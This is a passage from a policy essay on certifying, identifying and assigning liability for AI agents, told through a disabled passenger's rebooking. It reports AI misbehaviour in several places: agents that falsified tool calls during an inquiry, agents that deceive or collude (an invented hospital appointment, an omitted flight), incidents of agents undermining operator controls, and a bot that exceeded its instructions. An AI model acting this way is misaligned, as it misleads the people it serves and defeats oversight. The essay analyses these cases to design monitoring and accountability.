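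| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reasons from its own data | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Agent also has its past queries and a list of sensitive combinations | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Agent also estimates what the questioner knows | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Agent votes several times by itself | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
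| Agents share histories and vote | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

With Qwen and Gemini, sharing histories blocked most attacks and let more harmless requests through than the other strong defences did. With GPT-5, sharing histories had no clear advantage over giving an agent only the list and its own history. The best combination of model and defence handled both the harmful request and its harmless counterpart correctly in only 62% of pairs.

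The list of sensitive combinations also made the task easier than it would be in practice. In the rebooking, nobody may have thought to list refrigerated medicine and flights every six months. An agent that looks for hostile intent may not help either, because the insurer receives both messages as a normal part of paying a claim.

Chugh and colleagues propose a broader design, with layers for identity, reliable messaging, limits on actions, conversation rules for each task, and enforcement. The conversation rules could require proof of a cancellation before an agent acts on it, which would stop the deception seen in their tests. However, they warn that an individual with only a local view may be unable to detect collusion. Some misconduct would therefore have to be investigated afterwards.

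The July inquiry used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and at least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. A group monitor therefore needs records that the agents can't alter. Even accurate records may not settle responsibility, because network logs alone cannot establish who is accountable when one agent delegates a task and another chooses the service (*Agentic Communication Networks*, 2026).

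OpenAI could give investigators records from all its agents, but no one could do the same for agents run by an airline, a contractor and an insurer. Tomašev and colleagues note that when agents belong to different organisations, there may be no single party that can see the state of the whole system. An airline may refuse to share its prices and contracts with a monitor that its competitors also use, and privacy law may restrict the transfer of passengers' data. The monitor would also create a new risk for the passenger, because it would hold all the clues to her illness.

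A narrower monitor could run in a trusted execution environment, receive only messages about one claim, and return only an approval or refusal for the next message. The organisations could verify its code through attestation without seeing each other's messages. A refusal would still reveal to the contractor that the insurer already had related information about her.

For the rebooking, the check would be better placed at the insurer, which already receives both messages. An attested program there could read the bill and the flight history, confirm that the policy covers them, and give the rest of the company only the amount to pay. No other organisation would have to share anything more. But the insurer would have to agree to this arrangement, and it is the party that could profit from knowing her diagnosis.

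## Who writes the standards and certifies the agents

If the insurer ran such a filter on its own terms, it would decide what it may learn about the passenger, whether its program complies, and what happens when the program fails. Outsiders have more reason to trust the result when separate parties hold these powers. One party sets the rules, another certifies agents against them, and someone can withdraw an undeserved certificate. Separate parties have held the same powers on the web for years, so its history is a useful precedent.

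### How browsers came to trust certificate authorities

In the mid-1990s, Netscape shipped its browser, then the dominant one, with a list of certificate authorities the browser would accept. Users never chose these authorities, and most didn't know the list existed. Browser makers later made the requirements for joining their lists stricter, and an authority now has to publish its procedures and have an outside auditor examine them every year. In 2005, authorities and browser makers founded the CA/Browser Forum, which writes the minimum rules for issuing certificates.

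A certificate authority can revoke a certificate it issued to a website, but only a browser maker can remove the authority from the browser's list of trusted authorities. Browser makers have this power because few websites would buy a certificate that triggers a warning in Chrome, not because a law grants it.

In July 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue a certificate for Google's domains. Browsers accepted it because DigiNotar was on their lists of trusted authorities, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of Gmail users, nearly all of them in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the break-in, counted 531 fraudulent certificates and about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the Google certificate.

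DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it didn't warn the browser makers or the public. The attack came to light in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. Chrome had a built-in record of the keys that genuine Google certificates used, so it detected the false one. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company, which had passed its regular audits, was bankrupt before the end of September.

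Any authority on the list could certify any domain, so the security of every website depended on the weakest authority. If each of 100 authorities had a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, and the break-ins were independent, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Google also could not see what certificates other companies were issuing in its name.

### Public logs and browser sanctions

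Google engineers proposed a remedy for the second problem, called Certificate Transparency, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends the contents to a public log.
2. The log returns a signed promise to add the entry, usually within a day.
3. The authority supplies this promise with the certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks one.
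4. Domain owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. Proving that an entry is among n others takes only about log₂ n hashes, or 30 for a billion certificates. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018. An attacker can no longer expect to keep a false certificate secret, though it still works until someone notices it.

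The logs also gave browser makers evidence for sanctions. In 2015, Google found in them a certificate for its own domain that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission. After further failures, Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would stop accepting Symantec's certificates. But so many websites depended on them that Chrome did not reject them all until October 2018, by which time Symantec had sold the business. Browsers had dropped DigiNotar, a small authority, within days. If one certifier dominated the market for agents, relying parties could find it just as hard to drop as Symantec.

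### Certifying a fact and certifying a judgement

Before issuing an ordinary web certificate, the authority gives the applicant a random code to put on the domain's website and checks whether it appears there. Software can do this in seconds, and two competent authorities will reach the same answer.

A certificate that the airline's agent does not mislead passengers would rest on a judgement, and competent certifiers could disagree about it, as Im's two annotators did. Public logs would also help less, because nobody could tell from a log entry alone that an ethics certificate was undeserved, whereas Google could recognise a certificate it had never requested.

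For an "extended validation" web certificate, an authority confirms that a legally registered company is behind the website, as well as checking control of the domain name. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate for it. Stripe is also the name of a large payments company in California. Everything in Carroll's certificate was true, but a visitor could easily have thought the site belonged to the payments company.

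Privacy seals are a closer precedent, because they certify conduct. TRUSTe, a private organisation, let websites display its seal if they met its privacy requirements. In a study first released in 2006, Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against the ratings of a service that tested websites for spam and unwanted software. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He argued that dubious sites have the most to gain from a seal, so a lenient certifier attracts them. BBBOnline, a stricter programme, didn't have this problem. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review in over 1,000 cases.

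Annual reviews would be too rare for agents. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. To be 95% confident that the airline's agent misleads fewer than 1% of passengers, a certifier needs 299 independent tests without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. If the airline changes the agent's instructions every week and each version needs its own tests, the certifier must run more than 15,000 tests a year.

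### What the standards bodies have issued

Most current work on standards for agents avoids such judgements. The table lists the main steps with dates, and two older standards that do address ethics.

| Body | Step and date | Subject | Ethical conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Concept paper, 5 February 2026 | Identity and authorisation | No |
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative, 17 February 2026 | Interoperability, security and identity | No |
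| NIST | Ten design tenets, 27 October 2026 | Identity, limits on access, records | No |
| IETF | Session on auditing agents, November 2026 | Records of requests, delegation and actions | Only as evidence |
| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | Focus group's first meeting in person, due 30 November 2026 | Identity, delegated authority, accountability | No |
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI | Partly |
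| IEEE | IEEE 7000, 2021 | How designers identify and address ethical concerns | Yes, during design |

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes an initiative with three parts. NIST will support industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, encourage open-source protocols, and fund or conduct research on agent security and identity. NIST wants the public to trust agents, but the announcement doesn't cover how an agent should treat the people it deals with.

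The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update reports that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST told a conference that standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts such work. He also warned of "consent exhaustion", in which people receive so many requests for approval that they stop reading them.

The responses led to the ten tenets in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Under the tenets, the passenger's agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access to her booking would be minimal, temporary and revocable. A person would step in when more was at stake, and the agent could not alter the record of its actions. These safeguards would not stop the agent from inventing a hospital appointment.

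NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to run demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example systems. In November, the programme for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) still listed the demonstration project as planned. NIST doesn't seem to have published its planned interoperability profile either.

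NIST and two US security agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls. The practices apply to incidents during training and evaluation, such as the one at OpenAI in July, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They don't cover an agent that misleads a customer while following its operator's instructions.

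**The IETF.** At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth working group held a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running programs. They discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it (Flanagan, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, 2026). The airline might need to know which copy is working on the passenger's booking, or only that the copy has authority to change it. Some of the OAuth group's ideas are at an early stage, and a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the group discusses it (Flanagan, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, 2026).

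The session on auditing came closest to addressing ethical conduct. The IETF had declined a request for such a session in July, according to the history of Kühlewind's proposal *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). The IETF's November agenda describes the session as a preliminary discussion of scope and a possible charter, not a meeting of an established working group.

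In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a design for such audits. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight, and her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. She ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel, and she can't tell which of the three agents was at fault. Under the proposal, the user's side would record what she asked for, each agent would record its actions and delegations, and outside services would record what they did. A shared identifier would link the records.

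They recommend keeping an agent's records separate from the agent, because a record that an agent keeps about itself can't settle a dispute with an outsider. Agents could also keep the records themselves and send each other copies, but this requires more trust in their operators. Either way, the records are for establishing what happened after the fact, and the proposal doesn't cover using them to stop an action. In the rebooking, the records could show that the airline's agent looked up the 9.40 flight and then left it out of its answer, but someone would still have to decide whether the omission was misleading.

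The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing. IETF participants may disagree about a standard's content even when they want one. In a non-binding show of hands in July, participants favoured forming a working group on agent protocols by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed initial scope by 124 to 38, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

Another IETF group is developing a standard way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. As Flanagan notes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), the group isn't trying to enforce these preferences or determine whether an AI system respected them. A shared format for agents' values could have the same limits and still be useful, because it would at least let the passenger's agent compare what airlines promise.

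The FIDO Alliance's existing standards let people sign in with passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys. At its 2026 conference, an executive of iProov, which sells biometric checks, raised the problem that an agent can be authenticated with a valid passkey without anyone having verified its specific intent. A standard that solved this would establish what the passenger wanted, but not whether the airline's agent treated her fairly.

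China has a national standard for connecting agents that includes unified identity management. A single identity system could make it harder for an operator to discard an agent's bad record and start again, but it would not define what counts as bad conduct.

Estonia plans to provide identities for agents. It already gives residents identity cards that they can use to sign documents. In 2017, researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 of these cards, and the government suspended the affected certificates until their holders updated them. An authority that issues most of a country's agent identities would need a plan for suspending and updating flawed certificates, since a sudden suspension could stop thousands of honest agents in the middle of their work.

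The ITU's focus group, which Biometric Update describes as part of a joint effort with the World Bank, is collecting examples from governments. The World Bank's Eichholtzer recommends that services keep a register of trusted agents. "Trusted" here mainly means the service can verify the agent and its authority.

**Standards on ethics.** IEEE 7000 sets out a process for designers to ask the people a system will affect what they value, and to turn the answers into requirements, but it doesn't prescribe the values. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an auditor certify that an organisation has procedures for managing its AI, including its effects on people. An airline could follow both and still deploy an agent that doesn't mention the 9.40 flight, because neither standard tests what an agent says to a particular passenger.

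### Whose ethics a shared layer would carry

A standards body that wanted to cover conduct would have to choose whose rules to adopt. There are three main proposals.

One proposal is a **fixed common minimum**, a set of basic requirements that every certified agent would have to meet, much like the "universal ethical floor" of Watson and colleagues' superego agent. A passenger with only one airline to choose from would still have some protection, and a certificate would mean the same thing in every country. Certifiers could also share tests and compare results.

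Agreeing on what the minimum contains is difficult. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019. Transparency appeared in 73 and fairness in 68, but the guidelines differed substantially on what these principles meant and required. The two agents in the rebooking have the same problem, since both have a rule called "do not mislead" but the rule requires different things of each. A minimum that forbids only plain lies would probably get wide support, but it would let the airline's agent leave out the 9.40. A stricter minimum would impose somebody's view of honesty on everyone else, and a standards body dominated by a few companies or countries would have a weak claim to choose that view.

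The users or communities who live with an agent's decisions could choose its rules, as with Watson and colleagues' library of constitutions. This allows for differences between users. One passenger may want her agent to say nothing about her health, while another would send her whole medical file if it got her a better seat. Communities can also write rules together. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for an AI model. Only about half of the ideas in the resulting constitution were also in the one Anthropic had written.

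However, the passenger can choose rules only for her own agent. The airline chooses its agent's rules, and if it chooses lenient ones, a certificate that the agent follows them would mean little. A group's choice of rules can also harm people outside the group, or members who were outvoted.

**Law alone.** Legislatures and courts have a better claim than a company or standards body to decide what people owe each other, and they can order compensation. Existing law also covers parts of the rebooking. EU Regulation 1107/2006 forbids airlines to refuse a booking because of a disability, except to meet safety requirements or when the size of the aircraft or its doors makes it physically impossible to carry the passenger. An airline that refuses on these grounds must still make reasonable efforts to offer an acceptable alternative. This helps with the earlier question of whether to count requests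 for aircraft whose doors were too small, because the airline still has a duty to the passenger even if the refusal may be lawful. EU consumer law also prohibits some misleading omissions, so the airline's failure to mention the 9.40 might be illegal.

But these rules don't apply everywhere, and the consumer rules protect the passenger from the airline without stopping her agent from inventing a hospital appointment. The test for an omission is whether it would affect an average consumer's decision, and it isn't obvious how to apply that when software reads the answer. Biometric Update notes that the law of delegation developed around human representatives such as estate agents. Laws also take years to change, while an airline can rewrite its agent's instructions in an afternoon.

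It seems best to treat the law as the minimum and let organisations make stricter promises that a certifier can test. One such promise could be to list every suitable flight before noon, which was suggested earlier as the basis for a deposit. The certificate would name this promise, the version of the agent and the date of the tests, and wouldn't call the agent "ethical", so the certifier would be attesting to something much closer to a fact. Someone still has to decide which promises are worth asking for, and the passenger's agent has to know which ones matter to her.

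### Who could certify an agent

A certifier needs access to the agent, enough expertise to test it, and no strong interest in the result. A private auditor can meet the first two conditions, but the airline would normally pay its fee. Suppose an agent that misleads passengers has a 20% chance of passing any one review. If the airline can try five auditors whose mistakes are independent, the agent has a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). A public log could reduce this problem if auditors had to record every review when it began and later publish the result, because anyone shown a pass could also see the failures.

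State lawmakers in the US have begun to address who may audit AI. Three measures from 2026 are relevant, though they deal with different things:

- California's SB 813 is about private bodies that assess AI under state supervision. In the version that Senator Jerry McNerney put forward in 2025, the attorney general would approve these bodies, which would certify AI models and applications against plans for reducing serious risks. They could withdraw a certificate, and the attorney general could withdraw their approval.
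- California's AB 1405 concerns the auditors. Its central idea is a state register in which they enrol, with a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct.
- Illinois' SB 315 is about outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, where the main concern is catastrophic harm.

These measures address serious risks from AI models, developers' safety practices and the auditors themselves. They don't provide for audits of whether an airline's agent misleads passengers or offers wheelchair users worse flights. A developer could pass a safety audit, and an airline could then use its model in an agent that leaves out the 9.40 flight. The airline writes the agent's instructions and connects it to the booking system, so an audit of the model alone would miss the cause.

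The 2025 version of SB 813 is still a useful design because it separates the powers more clearly than the web does. The state would approve the certifiers and could remove them, so they would answer to someone other than their customers. But these private certifiers would also propose the plans they certify against, which gives them a large part in setting the rules. A certifier that wanted more business could propose a lenient plan, as TRUSTe's experience suggests, and the attorney general's office would need enough technical knowledge to notice.

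In the rebooking case, aviation regulators might be better placed than a general AI auditor because they already handle complaints about the treatment of disabled passengers and can demand an airline's records. Disability organisations could help write the tests, since they are more likely to know which omissions leave a passenger stranded. They could also carry out some of the disguised tests described earlier.

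The travel companies could do what browser makers do and decide which certificates their agents accept. If the largest companies rejected a careless certifier, it would quickly lose its customers. But travel companies often earn commission from airlines, so they may hesitate to reject a profitable partner's certificate. Browser makers have similar conflicts, since Google makes Chrome and also runs a certificate authority. Outsiders can check Google's decisions against the public certificate logs, but they could check a travel company's decisions only if certifiers published their tests and failures as well as the certificates.

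## Exclusion, privacy and liability

When a travel company stops accepting a certifier's certificates, it also shuts out every airline that relied on them. Whoever decides which agents to trust therefore decides who may trade. Even fair rules favour large companies. If a certificate costs €50,000 a year, a travel company with a million bookings pays 5 cents per booking, while one with a thousand pays €50. In the main disputes so far, though, the companies have refused outside agents without assessing their conduct.

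### Amazon and Perplexity

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had already told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, and it sued Perplexity in November 2025. A district court barred the assistant from the store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August.

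Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026) writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Perplexity probably hadn't done so. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to the company's servers, which return instructions for navigating the store. Only the browser communicates with Amazon's computers, so the judges concluded that the user accesses them and that the assistant is the user's tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

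Amazon argued that the assistant created security risks and might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith found the evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's. Smith also thought a ban would harm consumer choice. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Amazon sells its own AI agents.

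The ruling leaves Amazon free to restrict access to its store through its terms of service, so it doesn't give agents a right to enter. In September the court left its decision in place, and Amazon turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon amended its complaint and blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

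On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge had narrowed Amazon's amended complaint but let the company pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads.

A trust layer depends on agents identifying themselves, and this dispute gives them a reason not to. Comet didn't send a label telling Amazon that an agent was active, and Amazon could have used one to block it. If sites automatically refuse agents that identify themselves, only agents that hide what they are will get in.

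### United and Delta

United Airlines announced its own restrictions on 11 November 2026. Agents now need written permission to use its website or app, and even an assistant that the traveller supervises counts as an agent, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. United says it will cancel unauthorised agents' bookings, except those made before the announcement. Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that travel agencies can't use third-party agents either, and that they need permission for their own AI tools. Under such a policy, the passenger's agent could pass every identity check and still be unable to rebook her.

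CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports United's reasons for the ban. Customers who share their passwords may expose sensitive data, and agents may make unwanted purchases or spend customers' miles. An agent that checks a passenger in could also break federal rules, because a person has to confirm that the bags contain nothing banned.

These concerns are real but don't justify refusing every agent. A signed delegation with a spending limit would remove the need to share a password and reduce the risk of unwanted purchases. The check-in rule doesn't apply to changing a booking. United also has a commercial reason to refuse agents. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman." JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry such middlemen could eventually ask to be paid, according to Islands'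 *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*.

United exempts accessibility tools, but an AI agent could be both an accessibility tool and a banned assistant. For example, someone who can't use a keyboard might rely on an agent to complete the booking form.

Delta is more selective. In *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*, Shaikh reports that Bastian, Delta's chief executive, says the airline can recognise agents and will answer their questions about fares. For anything more, he says, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is", and Delta will allow only what it knows Lisa wants. This seems the better approach, because a fare search can do little harm. If Lisa signed a delegation, Delta would not have to guess what she wants.

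So far, few customers are affected. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in one week around Halloween, of which agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*.

Competition law provides some protection. US law generally lets a company choose its trading partners, so an airline with several rivals can usually refuse agents. EU law is stricter with dominant companies. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority fined Ryanair about €256 million for obstructing travel agencies, partly by requiring extra identity checks for passengers who had booked through them. Ryanair said it would appeal. Identity checks can therefore exclude competitors even when they serve a real purpose. A regulator could check whether an airline holds its own agent to the same requirements, publishes them, and lets a rejected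 operator appeal to someone else.

### What a persistent identifier reveals

Suppose the passenger's agent uses the same decentralised identifier everywhere. The airline learns that the identifier belongs to someone who uses a wheelchair, a pharmacy learns that she buys refrigerated medicine, and a hotel learns that she stays near a hospital every six months. The three companies can use the identifier to match their records exactly, even if none of them knows her name. If one of them does know it, the others learn it when they combine their records.

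Two Comet users allege similar tracking in a lawsuit filed on 27 November 2026. They say the browser sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had turned off access to their browsing history. It allegedly also sent device and visitor identifiers that could link those visits over time, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. The lawsuit claims such addresses can reveal a person's health history, according to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

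A central register can collect much the same information, because its operator learns from each check which company the agent is dealing with and when. A published status list can prevent this. W3C, the web's standards body, has a format for such lists with at least 131,072 one-bit entries, or 16 kilobytes. The airline downloads the whole list and looks up one entry, so the issuer can't tell which agent the airline is checking. But each credential has a fixed position in the list, so companies that compare positions can again link the passenger's dealings.

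Her agent could use a different identifier for each company. It would also need a separate credential for each, because companies could otherwise match the issuer's signature.

### Proving a limit without revealing it

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove part of a credential and hide the rest. In a common method, the issuer hashes each field together with a random number, then signs the list of hashes. An agent dealing with an airline, for example, can withhold the passenger's name and reveal only the fields it chooses, with their random numbers. The airline recomputes the hashes of those fields and checks them against the signed list.

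This method can reveal or hide her €80 spending limit, but it can't show that the limit is at least €62. A chain of hashes can. With H as the hash function, it works like this:

1. Her bank picks a secret random number r and applies H to it 80 times. It signs the result, C = H⁸⁰(r), and gives r to her agent.
2. The airline asks for proof that the agent may spend €62. The agent applies H to r 18 times and sends the result, p = H¹⁸(r).
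3. The airline applies H to p another 62 times and gets C, which matches the value the bank signed.

An agent with a limit of €50 would need a number 12 steps before r, and nobody can feasibly run H backwards. The airline can't tell how many steps separate p from r, so it doesn't learn the limit. The agent should also sign the airline's nonce, so that nobody else can reuse p. The bank would have to issue a new C for each purchase, because a repeated C would be another persistent identifier. Some zero-knowledge proof systems avoid this by producing a different proof each time.

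An airline needs the passenger's name for the ticket, so anonymity mainly helps before she books. Her agent could ask five airlines about accessible flights and identify her only to the one she chooses. Even then, an airline that has carried her before could recognise her if she is the only person on the route with a wheelchair of that size.

### What anonymity costs

An agent that can't be recognised is hard to hold responsible. It could reserve all the accessible seats on a flight, let the reservations lapse, and return the next day under a new identity. Hiding who uses a wheelchair could prevent an airline from quoting wheelchair users higher fares, but an auditor then couldn't compare the offers made to wheelchair users with those made to other passengers.

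One compromise is to give an agent an identifier that stays the same at one airline but differs elsewhere. The airline can then refuse an agent that misbehaved there before, but it can't link the passenger to her pharmacy. A dishonest agent could still start again at another airline.

Alternatively, the agent could attach its operator's identity in encrypted form, to be opened only after a serious complaint. Three organisations could each hold part of the key, with any two parts needed to open it. If each organisation had a 5% chance of misusing its part in a given year, and these failures were independent, the chance that at least two would do so is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. But a government that could compel all three could identify the operator without a complaint. Full anonymity seems reasonable for an agent asking about flight times, but an agent that changes bookings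 or reserves scarce seats should be traceable through its encrypted identity.

### When a valid credential leads to harm

Knowing who operates an agent doesn't settle who has to pay for harm. Suppose the airline accepts only agents with a credential stating that they reported passengers' needs correctly in at least 99% of tests. The travel company's agent has a valid one. The passenger has told this agent she can't manage steps, but it tells the airline she can. The airline's agent moves her to a small aircraft that passengers board by stairs. In one version, she can't board and spends €400 on a hotel and another ticket. In another, staff try to carry her up and she breaks her wrist.

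The user is unlikely to be sued here because she is the victim, but the airline might argue that her agent's statement counts as hers. US law generally treats software as its user's tool, and in nearly every state electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects users' choice of agent, but it also makes users an obvious target for claims. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that pursuing users may be the more appropriate remedy, since a principal is responsible for an agent's conduct. However, Smith's opinion leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence).

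*United Airlines Moves To Ban Use Of AI Agents In Booking Flights* (Burg, 2026) reports that Sebastian Heyneman, a company founder, asked an AI bot to get him a speaking slot at Davos. Against his instructions, the bot agreed to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship. Whether such a deal binds the user may depend on whether the other side had good reason to think the bot had authority to make it. If the bot had carried a signed delegation, the organisers could have checked the limit of its authority.

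### The travel company and the airline

The passenger's strongest claim is probably against the travel company, for negligence or breach of contract, because it deployed the agent that made the mistake. The company's terms may limit what she can recover.

The airline also deployed an agent, and it can't easily blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statement about bereavement fares and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That decision doesn't bind US or EU courts, and the airline in the rebooking has a better defence than Air Canada had, because its agent relied on someone else's false statement.

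That defence may not matter for the broken wrist, because on most international flights the Montreal Convention makes an airline pay for injuries from accidents during boarding, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000), even if it wasn't at fault. The airline can reduce the payment if the passenger's negligence contributed to the injury, and it can try to recover the money from the travel company.

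Misleading omissions are harder to pursue in the US than in the EU, where consumers can seek compensation for unfair commercial practices. US federal law blocks most state consumer-protection claims about airlines' fares and services, but not claims that an airline broke its own promises. The Ninth Circuit held in 2018 that passengers can't sue under the federal law against disability discrimination by airlines, so they have to complain to the Department of Transportation.

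### The developer and the EU's new dates

If the fault lay in the AI model, the passenger might sue its developer. In the US, whether software counts as a product varies between states, and product liability usually doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the €400. The EU's new Product Liability Directive clearly includes software and doesn't require proof of negligence. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but does not by itself cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. The broken wrist could therefore qualify, but not the hotel bill, a disclosed diagnosis or a worse choice of flights. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

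The EU also postponed parts of its AI Act in July 2026. The main dates are now:

| EU duty | Applies from | In the rebooking |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for unlawful use of personal data | May 2018 | Covers an unlawfully disclosed diagnosis |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Protects the passenger, but not her agent |
| New product liability rules | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Could cover the broken wrist |
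| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Would cover an AI that prices health insurance, but probably not a rebooking agent |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Probably irrelevant |

The AI Act's duties come with fines, but the Act doesn't give the passenger a right to damages.

### The credential issuer

The certifier's credential may have been accurate even though the agent made a mistake. A success rate of 99% allows for one error in a hundred, so a single false statement by the agent doesn't show that the certifier was careless. A claimant would have a better case if the certifier had skipped its tests or ignored complaints.

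US courts can hold a business liable for information it prepared carelessly, but usually only to the limited group it meant to guide. That group might include the airline but not the passenger. Under the EU's rules on electronic identity, issuers of certain signed statements are liable for damage when they negligently break their duties. Issuers with "qualified" status have to prove that they weren't negligent. A credential about an agent's conduct may fall under these rules, but nobody seems to have tested this in court.

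Courts have already dealt with certifiers of dangerous products. A French company sold breast implants made with industrial silicone after a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that such a certifier had no general duty to inspect the implants or make surprise visits, but had to act on evidence that the implants might not meet legal requirements. The court left the conditions for liability to national law.

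The credential could leave the passenger worse off. The airline can argue that it reasonably relied on a valid credential, and the certifier can argue that it never promised perfection. The travel company can blame the model, but the model's developer has no obligation to cover her hotel bill. It would be fairer for the airline to pay her first, as it does for injuries under the Montreal Convention, and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Signed messages would help it recover the money, and the airline would have a reason to prefer credential issuers that accept liability.

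### The Legal Context Protocol

Companies could settle some of these questions before their agents make a deal. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers arbitration cases, introduced the Legal Context Protocol in 2026. The protocol makes a deal's terms, the parties' consent and the available recourse readable by agents. For the rebooking, this information might amount to the following (an illustration, not the protocol's own notation):

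```
terms     the airline will list every suitable flight before noon
consent   the passenger agrees to share three facts
recourse  complaint to the airline, then an independent arbitrator
```

The passenger's agent could compare what each airline offers if something goes wrong, and avoid any that offers nothing. It could also keep a copy of that day's terms. The Value Context Protocol, by contrast, is mainly for declaring which rules an agent follows. The arbitration association has an interest in the outcome because it earns fees from the cases it administers.

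Readable terms don't resolve every dispute about consent. Her agent may be able to form a contract, but where EU law requires her explicit consent to share health data, the agent probably can't give it by accepting terms she never saw. An arbitration clause may not bind her either. EU law can treat compulsory arbitration as unfair to consumers, and US rules prevent airlines from using their contracts to stop passengers from suing in their local courts.

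The terms also bind only those who accept them. If the passenger and the airline agree on an arbitrator, that arbitrator can't order the model's developer or the certifier to pay unless they have agreed too. She would have to pursue each of them separately, which few people would do for €400.
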